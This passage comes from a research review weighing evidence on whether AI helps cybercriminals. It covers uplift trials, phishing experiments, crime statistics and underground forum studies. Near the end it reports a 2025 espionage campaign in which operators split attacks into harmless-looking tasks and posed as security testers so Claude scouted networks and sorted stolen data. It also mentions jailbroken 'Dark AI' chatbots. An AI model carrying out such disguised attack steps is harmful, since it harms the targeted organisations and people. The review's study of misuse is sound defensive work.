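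The result also does not show the limit of what agents in general can do. The model was inexpensive, costing about 7 or 8 dollars a person to use, or about 5 per cent of each participant's 1,000-yuan payment. By December 2026, Kovacs was reporting that much stronger models had beaten AISI's hardest range without human direction.

### Novices with code from a model

A trial with experienced testers can't show how much beginners would gain. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, studied 38 novices who made 101 attempts at eight tasks that a low-skilled, opportunistic attacker might try. Some used code written by mid-2025 models, while the comparison group had only the internet.

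Assisted participants got 0.88 steps further on average, a statistically significant difference (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71). They also did better on seven of the eight tasks, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

A second analysis, which combined a separate estimate for each task, was less conclusive. The estimated chance that a randomly chosen assisted participant would outperform an unassisted one was 59 per cent (interval 46 to 72 per cent), where 50 per cent would mean no difference. Che and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to having only eight tasks. There is reasonable evidence that the code helped on these tasks, but less reason to be confident that it would help on others.

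Among people who completed tasks both with and without the code, weaker performers closed 47 per cent of the gap to the top performers on average. The code may not have caused all of that improvement, because people who do badly once are often partly unlucky and tend to do better next time even without help.

A larger competition, run by Hack The Box, the training company whose challenges Meta had used, produced results in the same direction. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports on 120 teams with AI agents under human oversight and 958 teams without AI. Of the teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges, 73 per cent of those with AI and 46 per cent of those without solved at least one. Across all teams, those with AI solved 3.2 times as many challenges as those without. Among the top 5 per cent, the ratio fell to 1.69, and the best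 team without AI outscored the best team with it.

With so many teams, chance can't explain a gap of 27 percentage points. But teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that set up an agent may already have been more skilled or more determined. Hack The Box, which sells training to security chiefs, presents the contest as a realistic comparison for those deciding how to equip their teams. Its commercial interest and the lack of random assignment are both reasons not to treat the 3.2 figure as uplift.

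### Why the results differ

The four studies that compared people with and without a model's help under controlled conditions differed in almost every important respect.

| Study | Participants | Help | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | 62 experts and non-experts | Llama 3 chatbot, 2024 | No significant uplift |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people below expert level | Chatbots, 2025 | Mostly insignificant uplift; almost nobody finished the harder chains |
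| Che and colleagues | 38 novices | Code from mid-2025 models | 0.88 more steps |
| Yu and colleagues | 40 mostly experienced testers | Agent, 2026 | Mean score about 2.5 times as high |

The point estimates from Meta and RAND were higher for less skilled people, but the largest clear gain came among experienced testers, so participants' skill alone doesn't explain the pattern. Both results can be true because the same help can have very different effects depending on how hard the task is for the person.

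The S-shaped curve used for Epoch AI's index can illustrate this. Suppose a model adds two units of ability to everyone, and a person whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time.

| Ability minus difficulty, without AI | Success alone | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 6.6 |
| −1 | 27% | 73% | 46 points | 2.7 |
| +2 | 88% | 98% | 10 points | 1.1 |

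People slightly below a task's level gain most when the gain is measured as a difference, and the weakest people gain most when it is measured as a ratio. Novices facing RAND's harder chains may have been so far below the required level that a chatbot made no visible difference, while Yu and colleagues' testers were close enough for an agent to get many of them into the internal network. A claim that AI helps novices most is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task and whether the gain is a difference or a ratio.

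Whether people have a chatbot or an agent matters at least as much. Officials worry most about novices using agents, but none of these studies randomly assigned agents to novices, so this combination has the least direct evidence.

Model date is hard to separate from this, because RAND's retest replaced both the chatbots and the models behind them. There is good evidence that newer models alone make a large difference. Llama 3 405B, which gave Meta's volunteers no significant uplift, also failed every time it tried to run an exploit on its own. UK AISI reports that on its 32-step corporate range, GPT-4o, a model from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 with the same budget.

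Whether a trial detects an effect can also depend on which outcome it measures. RAND's main result counted only completed attack chains, so a participant who stopped one step short counted the same as one who never started. Yu and colleagues gave points for each finding, and Che and colleagues counted steps. Partial credit makes smaller gains visible, but some of those gains may never lead to a successful attack.

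People also improve with practice. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice who had never used generative AI would probably show little uplift, but might succeed after six months of learning to use it. A one-day trial would not measure this improvement. Another researcher pointed out that safety decisions often depend on what people will be able to do with a model a few years after its release, while trials measure what they can do with it now.

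Volunteers have different motives from criminals, and a trial can test only a few ways of attacking. Finding no uplift on one attack route doesn't rule it out on another. A positive result on artificial tasks may not show that a model helps with real attacks if the tasks don't resemble them, a concern raised by a researcher working on a cybersecurity study.

### Updating a trial without repeating it

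Researchers can rerun an automated test on every new model, but repeating a trial means recruiting new people. The new participants will also have more experience with AI than the original ones, which makes the results of the two trials harder to compare.

A cheaper option is to re-examine what the models told people in the original trial. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) did this for a 2025 biology trial. The transcripts showed that the chatbots had often given novices wrong advice, so the participants' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Models' advice had become more accurate by 2026.

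Researchers could also give the participants' questions from RAND's chat records to current models and check the answers. That would help show whether the novices failed because the advice was wrong or because they couldn't use it. It would not show whether they would have succeeded with better advice, or measure the benefit of an agent that carries out the steps itself.

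## Experiments with machine-written phishing messages

AI-assisted deception was the top threat in the ISACA and ISC2 surveys, but trials of hacking skill don't cover it. Researchers have tested it fairly directly by sending AI-written phishing messages to thousands of people and counting how many clicked.

Ordinary phishing sends one message to a large number of people and relies on a few falling for it. Spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient, for example by mentioning their work. It usually succeeds more often but takes more work, because someone has to research the target, write the message, perhaps translate it, and keep the conversation going if the target replies. A language model could reduce the work involved in all four tasks.

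### Early experiments at universities

In an experiment with 112 people, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues found that phishing emails written by GPT-4 drew more clicks than generic ones but fewer than those written by a skilled person. *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024) reports click rates of 19 to 28 per cent for the generic emails, 30 to 44 per cent for GPT-4's and 69 to 79 per cent for the skilled person's.

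A later experiment seemed to show that AI had caught up with human experts at writing phishing emails. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. The share who clicked was 12 per cent for an adapted spam email, 54 per cent for an email by human experts, 54 per cent for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself, and 56 per cent for AI emails that a person could correct.

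These percentages match 3 of 26 people clicking, 13 of 24, 14 of 26 and 14 of 25. The AI's advantage over spam is clear, at 42 percentage points with a margin of error of about 23. But the margin of error between AI and experts is about 28 points, so either could be much better than the other.

The experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tool wrote a separate email for each person based on what it found online. The experiment therefore doesn't show how AI compares with an expert who researches each target. The tool's profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases, partly because participants had given their university and field when they signed up.

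The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates, so its results are evidence about models from 2024 despite the later date. Microsoft has published the same two figures, 54 per cent for AI-automated phishing and 12 per cent for "standard attempts". If Microsoft's figures come from this experiment, a widely repeated claim about AI phishing is based on 17 clicks.

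### Older volunteers in California

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to send 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers from a seniors' community and a computer club. Each volunteer received one to three emails. Twelve people clicked, which is 11 per cent of the volunteers but 4.5 per cent of the emails. The per-email rate is fairer to compare with experiments that sent each person one email.

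The trial shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but it did not test whether it works better than human-written phishing because it had no human-written emails for comparison. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

According to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, five of the nine emails tested drew clicks, and none of those five came from ChatGPT or DeepSeek. This is weak evidence that some chatbots are less dangerous than others, because at the overall click rate of 4.5 per cent, the 33 emails from ChatGPT would have drawn no clicks about one time in five by chance.

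### Field tests inside organisations

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of personalised AI emails with both human-written and generic ones. It tested 7,741 employees of a German university as part of the university's security training. An automated system searched the web for each employee's email address, and small open-weight models turned the results into a profile and an email. A senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote to 100 other employees, and had five minutes to research each person and two minutes to write each email.

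Czybik and colleagues report that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, from 3.9 per cent for generic emails to 10.0 per cent. But every personalised email went to an employee with an online presence, while about 85 per cent of the generic emails that arrived went to employees the team had found nothing about online. Employees with an online presence also clicked on generic emails more often than those without one.

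The team had also sent generic emails to a random sample of people with an online presence, which allows a fairer comparison. As a share of delivered emails, the click rates in that population were:

| Email | Clicks / delivered | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised by a human | 24 / 99 | 24.2% |
| Personalised by AI | 330 / 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Generic, written by AI | 18 / 264 | 6.8% |
| Generic, written by humans | 14 / 283 | 4.9% |

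The AI-personalised email had roughly twice the click rate of the human-written generic email, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Its advantage over the AI-written generic email was borderline statistically significant. The human expert did more than twice as well as the AI.

Czybik and colleagues chose models that an attacker could run privately, the largest with 14 billion weights, so this last result doesn't show that people still write better phishing emails than the best AI. ChatGPT produced better profiles when they tried it on a few consenting people. More information about a target did not help the smaller models. People with the longest profiles clicked 6.3 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent for those with the shortest, and the emails based on long profiles tended to leave out specific details.

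Other field tests had broadly similar results. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), Bethany and colleagues sent emails to about 9,000 employees of an American university. AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the organisation worked as well as those written by communications professionals. A test at a professional services firm, *Impact of AI Personalization on Email Clicks and Conversions*, found that AI personalisation increased both clicks and the share of people who then completed the requested action. However, the test compared the new emails with past campaigns, so some of the increase may have come from other changes at the firm.

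The choice of generic email can matter as much as personalisation. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an experiment from 2017, before chatbots, in which emails to 7,225 students drew clicks from 13.3 per cent on average, but one about course registration drew clicks from 37.3 per cent. A researcher could therefore conclude that AI is useless to phishers if the baseline were that email, or that it is revolutionary if the baseline were a weak spam email.

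Phishing emails written without AI are also becoming hard to find as a baseline for comparison. Kaseya estimates that more than 83 per cent of phishing emails in 2025 contained AI-generated text, according to teiss' *Hackers using AI to generate phishing emails at scale, says Kaseya*. The estimate calls for caution because Kaseya sells email security and AI-written text is hard to identify. If it is even roughly right, ordinary phishing in 2026 is already partly machine-written.

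### What a click shows

In most of these experiments, a click led to a page explaining the test. In a real attack, the victim would usually have to do something more, such as enter a password, and the attacker would then have to get past any further login check and find something worth stealing. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a click alone is often not enough to compromise a system. Heiding and Lermen call the people who clicked "compromised", but none of those people lost money or banking details.

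Click rates can still be useful for comparing two emails sent under the same conditions. They are a poor guide to how many people would click outside the experiment, because the experimental conditions can raise or lower them. Czybik and colleagues had to warn employees that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered the rates. The participants who had signed up for marketing emails probably clicked more often because they had a reason to trust the emails they received.

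Researchers also usually arrange for their emails to get past spam filters, since they can't measure persuasion with emails that nobody receives. Czybik and colleagues did this, but they separately tested 3,949 emails against the university's commercial filter, which flagged only one. Filters may catch more once a campaign is under way and they can recognise a repeated sender.

Studies that ask for opinions are less realistic than those that measure behavior. Participants in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) rated AI-written emails based on public social media posts as less suspicious than real phishing emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) asked people to judge simulated workplace emails and report what they would do. Such studies can help explain why an email is convincing, but people looking for signs of fraud in a questionnaire behave differently from people reading their everyday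 email.

### Voices and week-long conversations

Experiments with voice phishing have been more artificial. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024), volunteers played employees of a fictitious company and took three calls without knowing the caller was an AI system. The secrets they were guarding weren't their own, so they lost nothing by giving one away. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) asked listeners to judge recorded openings of scam calls. The recordings contained no request for information, so the study measured whether the voices sounded human, not whether they could persuade anyone.

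Many frauds need a long conversation, and the evidence on these is more worrying, though thin. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) studied romance-baiting, in which scammers build an emotional bond over weeks before steering the victim into a fake investment. For seven days, participants texted two partners they believed were human. One was an AI agent and the other a university employee with six hours of training. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

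Among the 22 people who finished, 46 per cent (about 10) did as the AI asked and 18 per cent (about 4) did as the human asked. Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages. The difference in trust is better established than the difference in compliance, which could have disappeared if a few people had decided differently. The comparison is also limited because the two partners recommended different apps, and because the human partners were doing this as part of their normal job, whereas real scammers have months of practice and often work under threat of violence.

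### The cost of reaching one more target

A model can make phishing worse without being more persuasive than a person, because its emails can be cheaper to produce. In a made-up example, one email in ten gets a click and one click in 50 leads to a payment, whether a person or a model wrote the email. Getting one payment therefore takes 500 emails on average, which cost $2,500 if people write them at $5 each and $25 if a model writes them at 5 cents each.

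| | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per email | $5 | $0.05 |
| Cost per successful fraud | $2,500 | $25 |
| People worth targeting, out of 100,000 | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| Expected victims | 2 | 120 |

The third row assumes that 1,000 of the 100,000 people would lose more than $2,500 if deceived and 60,000 would lose more than $25. The number of victims rises sixtyfold even though the messages are no more persuasive. Total losses rise by less because most of the new victims have less to lose. In the expected-harm formula, attempts increase while damage per success decreases.

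Heiding and colleagues made a similar calculation with their 2024 results. They assumed that a successful fraud earns $136. They lacked crime data on the share of clicks that lead to a payment, so they used figures from marketing, with a middle value of 2.35 per cent. At an average Russian wage, an expert's email would lose about $1 and an AI's would earn about $1.58, although their click rates are almost identical. They concluded that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable.

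That conclusion depends on charging half an hour of labour for each recipient of the experts' email, even though the experts wrote one email for the whole group. If the half hour is divided among the 24 recipients, the experts' email earns about $1.60 per person, the same as the AI's. The calculation similarly charges 15 minutes for each recipient of ordinary spam. A spammer who sends one text to thousands of people spends almost no time on each, and would earn about 36 cents per email instead of losing a dollar. AI therefore saves a lot compared with writing to people individually, but very little compared with the mass mail criminals already send. Mass mailers gain mainly because they can now afford to personalise their emails.

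The German field test gives a better idea of the size of that gain. Its 4,010 AI emails cost $120, or about 3 cents each. At the same Russian wage, $120 would pay the human expert for about 190 emails, which would get about 45 clicks, compared with about 400 for the AI emails. The AI emails had less than half the click rate but would produce about nine times as many clicks for the same money.

Criminals may not be able to use all those clicks. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. From late 2024 onwards, the researchers asked 34 of them about AI, and all 34 reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish, translate and draft messages. They knew of no operation that had automated a whole scam. The main obstacle was cost, since forced labour was still cheaper than a model. Bosses also left the final step of extracting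 money to their most experienced staff, and they might continue to do so even if falling prices made automation affordable.

### Complaints and losses

If AI-written messages were greatly increasing fraud, crime statistics might show it. The FBI's complaint centre received about 115,000 phishing complaints in 2019 and nearly 300,000 in 2023. Most of that rise can't be due to chatbots, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Heiding and colleagues expected AI to keep the number rising, but complaints fell to 191,561 in 2025, with reported losses of $215 million, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026).

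The fall doesn't show that phishing has become less harmful, because people may have stopped reporting messages they simply deleted, and a fraud that begins with a phishing email may be recorded in another category. Total reported losses from internet crime rose by 26 per cent in 2025, to $20.9 billion. The FBI attributes $8.6 billion of that to investment fraud and $3 billion to business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate an executive or supplier to get a payment.

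For 2025, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, about 2 per cent of the total, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. These complaints involved $893 million in losses, about 4 per cent of all losses. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports the FBI's warning that these figures could be too low. Victims may not recognise AI-written emails, and some may wrongly blame AI.

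The FBI did not track complaints about AI-related fraud in 2024, so there is no trend data yet. A rise in 2026 would be hard to interpret, because more people will have heard of AI fraud and will mention it when they complain. Even an accurate count would not isolate AI's effect, because some of these frauds would have happened without it.

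## What criminals say on their own forums

Criminals know whether they used AI in a fraud, but their victims often can't tell. Many criminals discuss their work on underground forums, where they sell tools, trade stolen data, answer beginners' questions and complain about falling profits. Their posts show how people use AI outside the laboratory, but also include advertising, jokes and boasts.

In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) report what they believe is the first study of AI adoption across this whole community. They used CrimeBB, a Cambridge Cybercrime Centre archive of more than 100 million posts from over 15 years. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt", and kept the 97,895 matching threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and 10 December 2025.

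The team read about 3,200 of these threads closely. They drew 600 at random, half of them spread across topics, and used a language model to select 2,603 that seemed to be about coding or hacking with AI. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

About a fifth of the threads that the model picked were irrelevant. The rest, taken alone, made AI coding look like a major activity, but the random threads showed that other uses were far more common. Large counts from security companies can also mislead. Flashpoint, which sells intelligence about online threats, reports more than 22 million illicit posts about AI and crime in the first half of 2026, but a post about AI may be an advert or a link to a news story.

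### Two scenarios

Hughes and colleagues described two scenarios, one for the largest change they thought AI might bring and one for the smallest. They named the larger one "Stand-Alone Complex", after a Japanese science-fiction series. In it, one person could buy a package of AI agents that does most of the work of a criminal gang. The package would still need some human help because the tools would be unreliable and the police and technology companies would keep responding.

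In the smaller scenario, "vibercrime", criminals use AI for programming and routine administration, but their businesses work much as before. Skilled programmers save some time, while beginners flood the market with fragile tools that they don't understand. The name comes from "vibe coding", which means asking a model for software in plain language and paying little attention to the code.

Even in vibercrime, the smaller scenario, AI makes it easier for beginners to start. The team found little sign of this on the forums up to the end of 2025, so AI had helped beginners less than it does in that scenario.

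### "Dark AI" products

From 2023, sellers advertised "Dark AI" chatbots, such as WormGPT, that supposedly had no guardrails and had often been trained for crime. These products received a lot of press coverage. On the forums, Hughes and colleagues found many requests for free access and long discussions about the future of hacking, but no significant evidence that beginners had successfully used the products to learn hacking or build working tools. Users complained that the code didn't work unless an expert corrected it.

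People who said they had developed one of the best-known products admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They had used a freely available model. The Cambridge team also cites a 2023 study which found that 212 criminal AI services relied on just eight underlying systems.

WormGPT's creator closed the original in August 2023, according to the security company Rapid7. Later products with the same name share none of its code, and many pass requests to commercial models. Briefly's *For the price of Netflix, crooks can rent AI crime ops* reports an estimate by the security firm Group-IB that several vendors had a combined total of more than 1,000 users, at prices from $30 a month. At $30 each, 1,000 users would pay the vendors a total of $30,000 a month. Even several times that would be very little revenue for products said to be revolutionizing crime.

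Forum users were sceptical from the start. In November 2023, *Cybercriminals can’t agree on GPTs*, by the security company Sophos, reported widespread doubt. A year later, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported only a slight shift. In the Cambridge data, discussion of Dark AI declined from early 2024 as users turned to mainstream models.

Dark AI was also a poor substitute for the forums. Hughes and colleagues argue that the friendships and status beginners gain while learning to hack matter to them as much as the knowledge does. Several users complained about AI-written posts because they had come to the forum to talk to people.

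### Why coding skill is not the bottleneck

Hackers in the 1980s often built their own tools. Later, toolmakers found they could earn more by running the tools for customers, and much of cybercrime became a service industry. A criminal can now rent a network of hijacked computers or buy access to a company that someone else has broken into. Attack scripts and templates for fake websites also circulate widely, and sellers often give them away once they become less effective.

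A beginner on a forum already has working code and people who can explain it, and so has little reason to ask a model for an untested script. That may be why AI seemed less useful there than in *Script Kiddie Uplift*, where novices with AI-written code got somewhat further than novices who had only the internet.

Hughes and colleagues conclude that technical skill matters only marginally in high-volume cybercrime. Criminals who want to expand have more trouble with dull work such as administration, customer service and turning stolen goods into money.

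RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, similarly argues that ransomware criminals already have more potential victims than they can handle. The Cl0p group used a single flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit to steal data relating to more than a thousand victims, and there were signs that it struggled to manage them all. A model that found more flaws would not have solved that problem. RUSI attributes the growth of ransomware in the late 2010s largely to changes in business methods, such as targeting organisations instead of individuals and collecting payment in cryptocurrency.

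The argument is strong for crime that reuses old methods, but weaker for ambitious attacks, where Google's experts found that building the malware or exploit often took substantial resources. It also offers no lasting reassurance about high-volume crime, because if administration is the bottleneck, an agent that could negotiate with a thousand victims at once would help criminals a great deal, even if it couldn't write an exploit.

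Up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents doing such work, and no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability or meaningfully improve malware. Experienced programmers said that AI saved them time on ordinary code, often for their legitimate jobs or hobbies. When one user shared an AI-assisted method for hiding malware, another joked that it would make a security analyst's job easy.

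### Where criminals did use AI

Criminals adopted AI most readily for schemes that already relied on automation and earned very little per page or message. They filled spam websites with generated text to attract advertising money, produced cheap e-books, ran social media bots and wrote messages for romance scams. As with phishing, the main attraction was producing large amounts of text at low cost.

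Most of these schemes still took a lot of manual work, and many were becoming less profitable. Owners of spam sites complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors. Some romance scammers thought potential victims were turning to AI companions instead. Criminals responded by producing more material, which increased the competition.

Hughes and colleagues consider harassment a more urgent problem than AI-assisted hacking. In 2023, one seller offered fake nude pictures of real women for a dollar each. The team suggests tracking such prices, because a rise could show that guardrails were making the pictures harder to produce.

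Guardrails did seem to hinder criminals. From late 2024, users struggled to bypass the guardrails on mainstream models, and any method they found usually stopped working within about a week. Some switched to models they could run themselves, which were slower and less capable. The security company ReliaQuest saw a seller raise the price of one type of official AI account from $140 to as much as $600, citing high demand, though nobody has confirmed the sales.

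This evidence is encouraging, but it may be out of date because the forum data ended before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

The team extended the study to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads, and read another 575 closely. The extra seven months added about 77,000 threads, roughly four times as many per month as before. Changes in the archive could explain some of the increase, but interest had probably grown a lot.

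From January 2026, forum users began using Claude widely for ordinary coding, at about the same time as legitimate software companies did. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get useful results. Others announced they had finished a program with AI, then found they couldn't make money from it. Prices for software work fell, and AI help stopped being an advantage because everyone had it.

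### Fraud discussions on Dread

*All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, November 2026) examines which parts of a fraud people discuss in connection with AI. The team collected 373,024 posts and comments written between February 2018 and January 2026 in nine communities on Dread, a forum that users reach through the anonymity network Tor. They sorted the communities into six stages of fraud, then searched the posts and comments for 32 AI-related expressions.

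| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking tools | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen card data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Forged documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Attacks on banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

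Only 8 of the 1,102 AI mentions came from execution and extraction, but these two stages made up less than 5 per cent of all posts and comments. If people had mentioned AI equally often at every stage, the two would have had about 52 mentions. The hacking community raises the average rate a great deal, however, and at the average rate outside that community they would have had about 24. People therefore mentioned AI about a third as often at these stages as in the other fraud discussions, which is a clear difference but smaller than it appears from the raw count.

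Sundriyal and colleagues describe AI discussion as concentrated in the early stages. The figures for forged documents don't fit this description well. The team classes forged documents as a late stage, yet people discussing them mentioned AI about as often as people discussing fraud methods.

Mentions are also an imperfect measure of use. The search terms did not include "AI" alone, and a fraudster who uses ChatGPT to translate a letter to a bank has little reason to say so. In the hacking community, posts about AI received no more replies than other posts, which the team takes as a sign that AI had become routine. The team acknowledges that the near-absence of mentions in the last two stages could reflect a real limit, a delay, or a reluctance to discuss operations on semi-public forums.

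### What silence can show

Both studies rely partly on what forum users did not say. We can learn little from open forums about state hackers or closed criminal groups, and a skilled user with a profitable method has good reason to keep it secret. Some discussion may also have moved to Telegram or Discord.

Hughes and colleagues accept these limits, but argue that a really useful tool would normally produce a visible market. People would sell the tool and instructions for using it, and customers would ask for help. Users could also gain status by showing that their methods worked. The forums already had an active trade in chatbot accounts, so people were willing to sell AI services openly.

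The strength of this reply depends on who is silent. Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 50 per cent chance that AI has given beginners a large advantage. If it has, there is an 80 per cent chance of a visible market, and if it hasn't, there is a 10 per cent chance that hype creates one anyway. Finding no market then lowers the probability of a large advantage to 18 per cent. For a closed group whose success has a 20 per cent chance of producing a visible market, with the other figures unchanged, the probability falls only to 47 per cent. This is why the forums are good evidence about beginners and very weak evidence about secretive experts.

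Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) partly fill this gap in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*. They studied 163 conversations from January to July 2025 on 21 forums, drawn from a collection that includes communities that vet their members. They also found curiosity mixed with doubts about AI's effectiveness and worries about security. Members of vetted forums may still keep their best methods to themselves. Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion* (2026) reports that investigators found at least one private workshop that used AI agents to develop malware, though the test data did not support the workshop's records of success.

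Forum users may also stop discussing a method once it works. Hughes and colleagues suggest that this is why discussion of AI-written articles peaked early in the Cambridge data and then declined. They saw no similar burst of shared successes in hacking, so the same explanation is less convincing there.

A more serious problem is that criminals may not need a market of their own if mainstream tools are good enough. When forum users asked for bots that could browse online marketplaces, others told them to use legitimate companies' agents. If an agent can carry out an attack from plain instructions, its user doesn't need to buy a special tool or a tutorial. The absence of a criminal market will therefore become weaker evidence as ordinary agents improve.

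Security companies say a market for AI tools appeared in early 2026. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports that the anti-ransomware company Halcyon counted 38 posts about AI-powered tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026. Its sources included forums and 77 Telegram channels. Most of the offers were for stolen accounts or for models with their guardrails bypassed, with prices starting at 10 cents. These posts are evidence of demand for AI, but not of criminals gaining new abilities from it.

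Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes more specialised offers, although Sophos has not verified the sellers' claims. Since January 2026, more criminals have advertised for people who can use AI for them. A service called Leak Bazaar, announced in March, claims to use machine learning to sort stolen company data into portions that buyers want. If it works, it would help criminals make money from stolen data, which is much closer to the bottleneck than writing code.

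### "Don't panic"

Hughes and colleagues' main advice to industry, policymakers and police is "don't panic". The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* adds the word "yet", and warns that the immediate danger comes from companies and the public adopting poorly secured AI systems. The advice is well supported for low-level criminals up to mid-2026. It does not apply to a state that wants to use a model such as Mythos Preview against a protected target, because the forums provide almost no evidence about that threat.

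Several developments could overturn the advice. Hughes and colleagues expect new criminal markets if legitimate businesses learn to automate whole jobs with agents. RUSI expects criminals to adopt agents widely only if their existing methods become much less profitable, so better defences could encourage them to innovate. Sundriyal and colleagues expect any substantial operational use to appear first in money laundering, where each case is different and users already ask one another for detailed help.

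Reports published after the forum data ended differ on how well criminals use AI. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) described a study that found criminals running attack campaigns with autonomous agents. Four days later, *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reported that Selena Larson of the security company Proofpoint was seeing many mistakes and little added sophistication. Both accounts could be right, since criminals can automate attacks and still make mistakes.

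AI could also increase cybercrime without making anyone a better hacker. From mid-2025, forum users grew more worried about losing programming jobs to AI. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push skilled developers into fraud and hacking, and that this may turn out to be AI's most important effect on cybercrime.

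## Misuse reports, incidents and vulnerability counts

Forum posts contain only what criminals choose to tell one another. AI companies and security firms have more direct evidence, because the companies keep records of what people ask their models to do and the firms examine networks that attackers have broken into. Few organisations have both kinds of evidence. An AI company can often read an attacker's instructions without learning whether the attack worked, while an investigator on the victim's network can work out what the attacker took without knowing whether a model helped.

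### How investigators infer that an attacker used AI

A provider's own records are the best evidence of misuse. Anthropic can see what a user asked Claude to do, how fast the requests arrived and what Claude did in response, but it can't see what the user did with other models. If an attacker scouts with one company's model and writes code with another's, each company sees only part of the attack. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately leaves no record with any provider.

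Attackers also disguise their accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes one group linked to China that tried to automate the opening of premium accounts and another that pooled accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Pooling can hide one person's pattern of requests among those of many others. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a criminal who instead used a stolen access key to attack further organisations for about three weeks, so the requests came from somebody else's account.

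Some misuse looks harmless even when it is fully visible. CSIS describes North Korean operatives who use false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology firms, sometimes holding three or four jobs at once, and who hide their faces with deepfakes in video interviews. OpenAI confirmed that these workers had used its models for coding assignments and interview preparation, as any job applicant might. Microsoft has observed North Korean groups using models to study published vulnerabilities, which defenders also study.

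Google has a wider view of misuse than most companies because it runs the Gemini models, investigates break-ins through its subsidiary Mandiant and analyses malware. Malware sometimes contains clear proof of AI use. PROMPTSPY, a malicious program for Android phones, sends a description of the screen to Gemini and follows the reply. CANFAIL, which Russia-linked attackers used against Ukrainian organisations, contains comments explaining that certain blocks of code do nothing. Google's analysts infer that a model wrote those blocks as camouflage.

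Malware that uses AI is not necessarily more dangerous as a result. LAMEHUG, a Russian malware program, has built-in instructions for a language model, but CrowdStrike found no meaningful gain in effectiveness, according to CSIS.

Many attacks leave no sign of whether the attacker used AI. Suppose that 300 break-ins involve AI and investigators recognise its use in one in ten of them, so they record 30 cases. If they learn to recognise it in one in five, the count will double to 60 even though attackers' use of AI has not changed.

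### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

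The operators chose the targets. Software built around Claude Code divided each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security firms that were testing defences. Claude scouted the networks, looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to intelligence services. The operators decided when to move from scouting to exploitation, whether to use the stolen passwords on further systems, and what to take.

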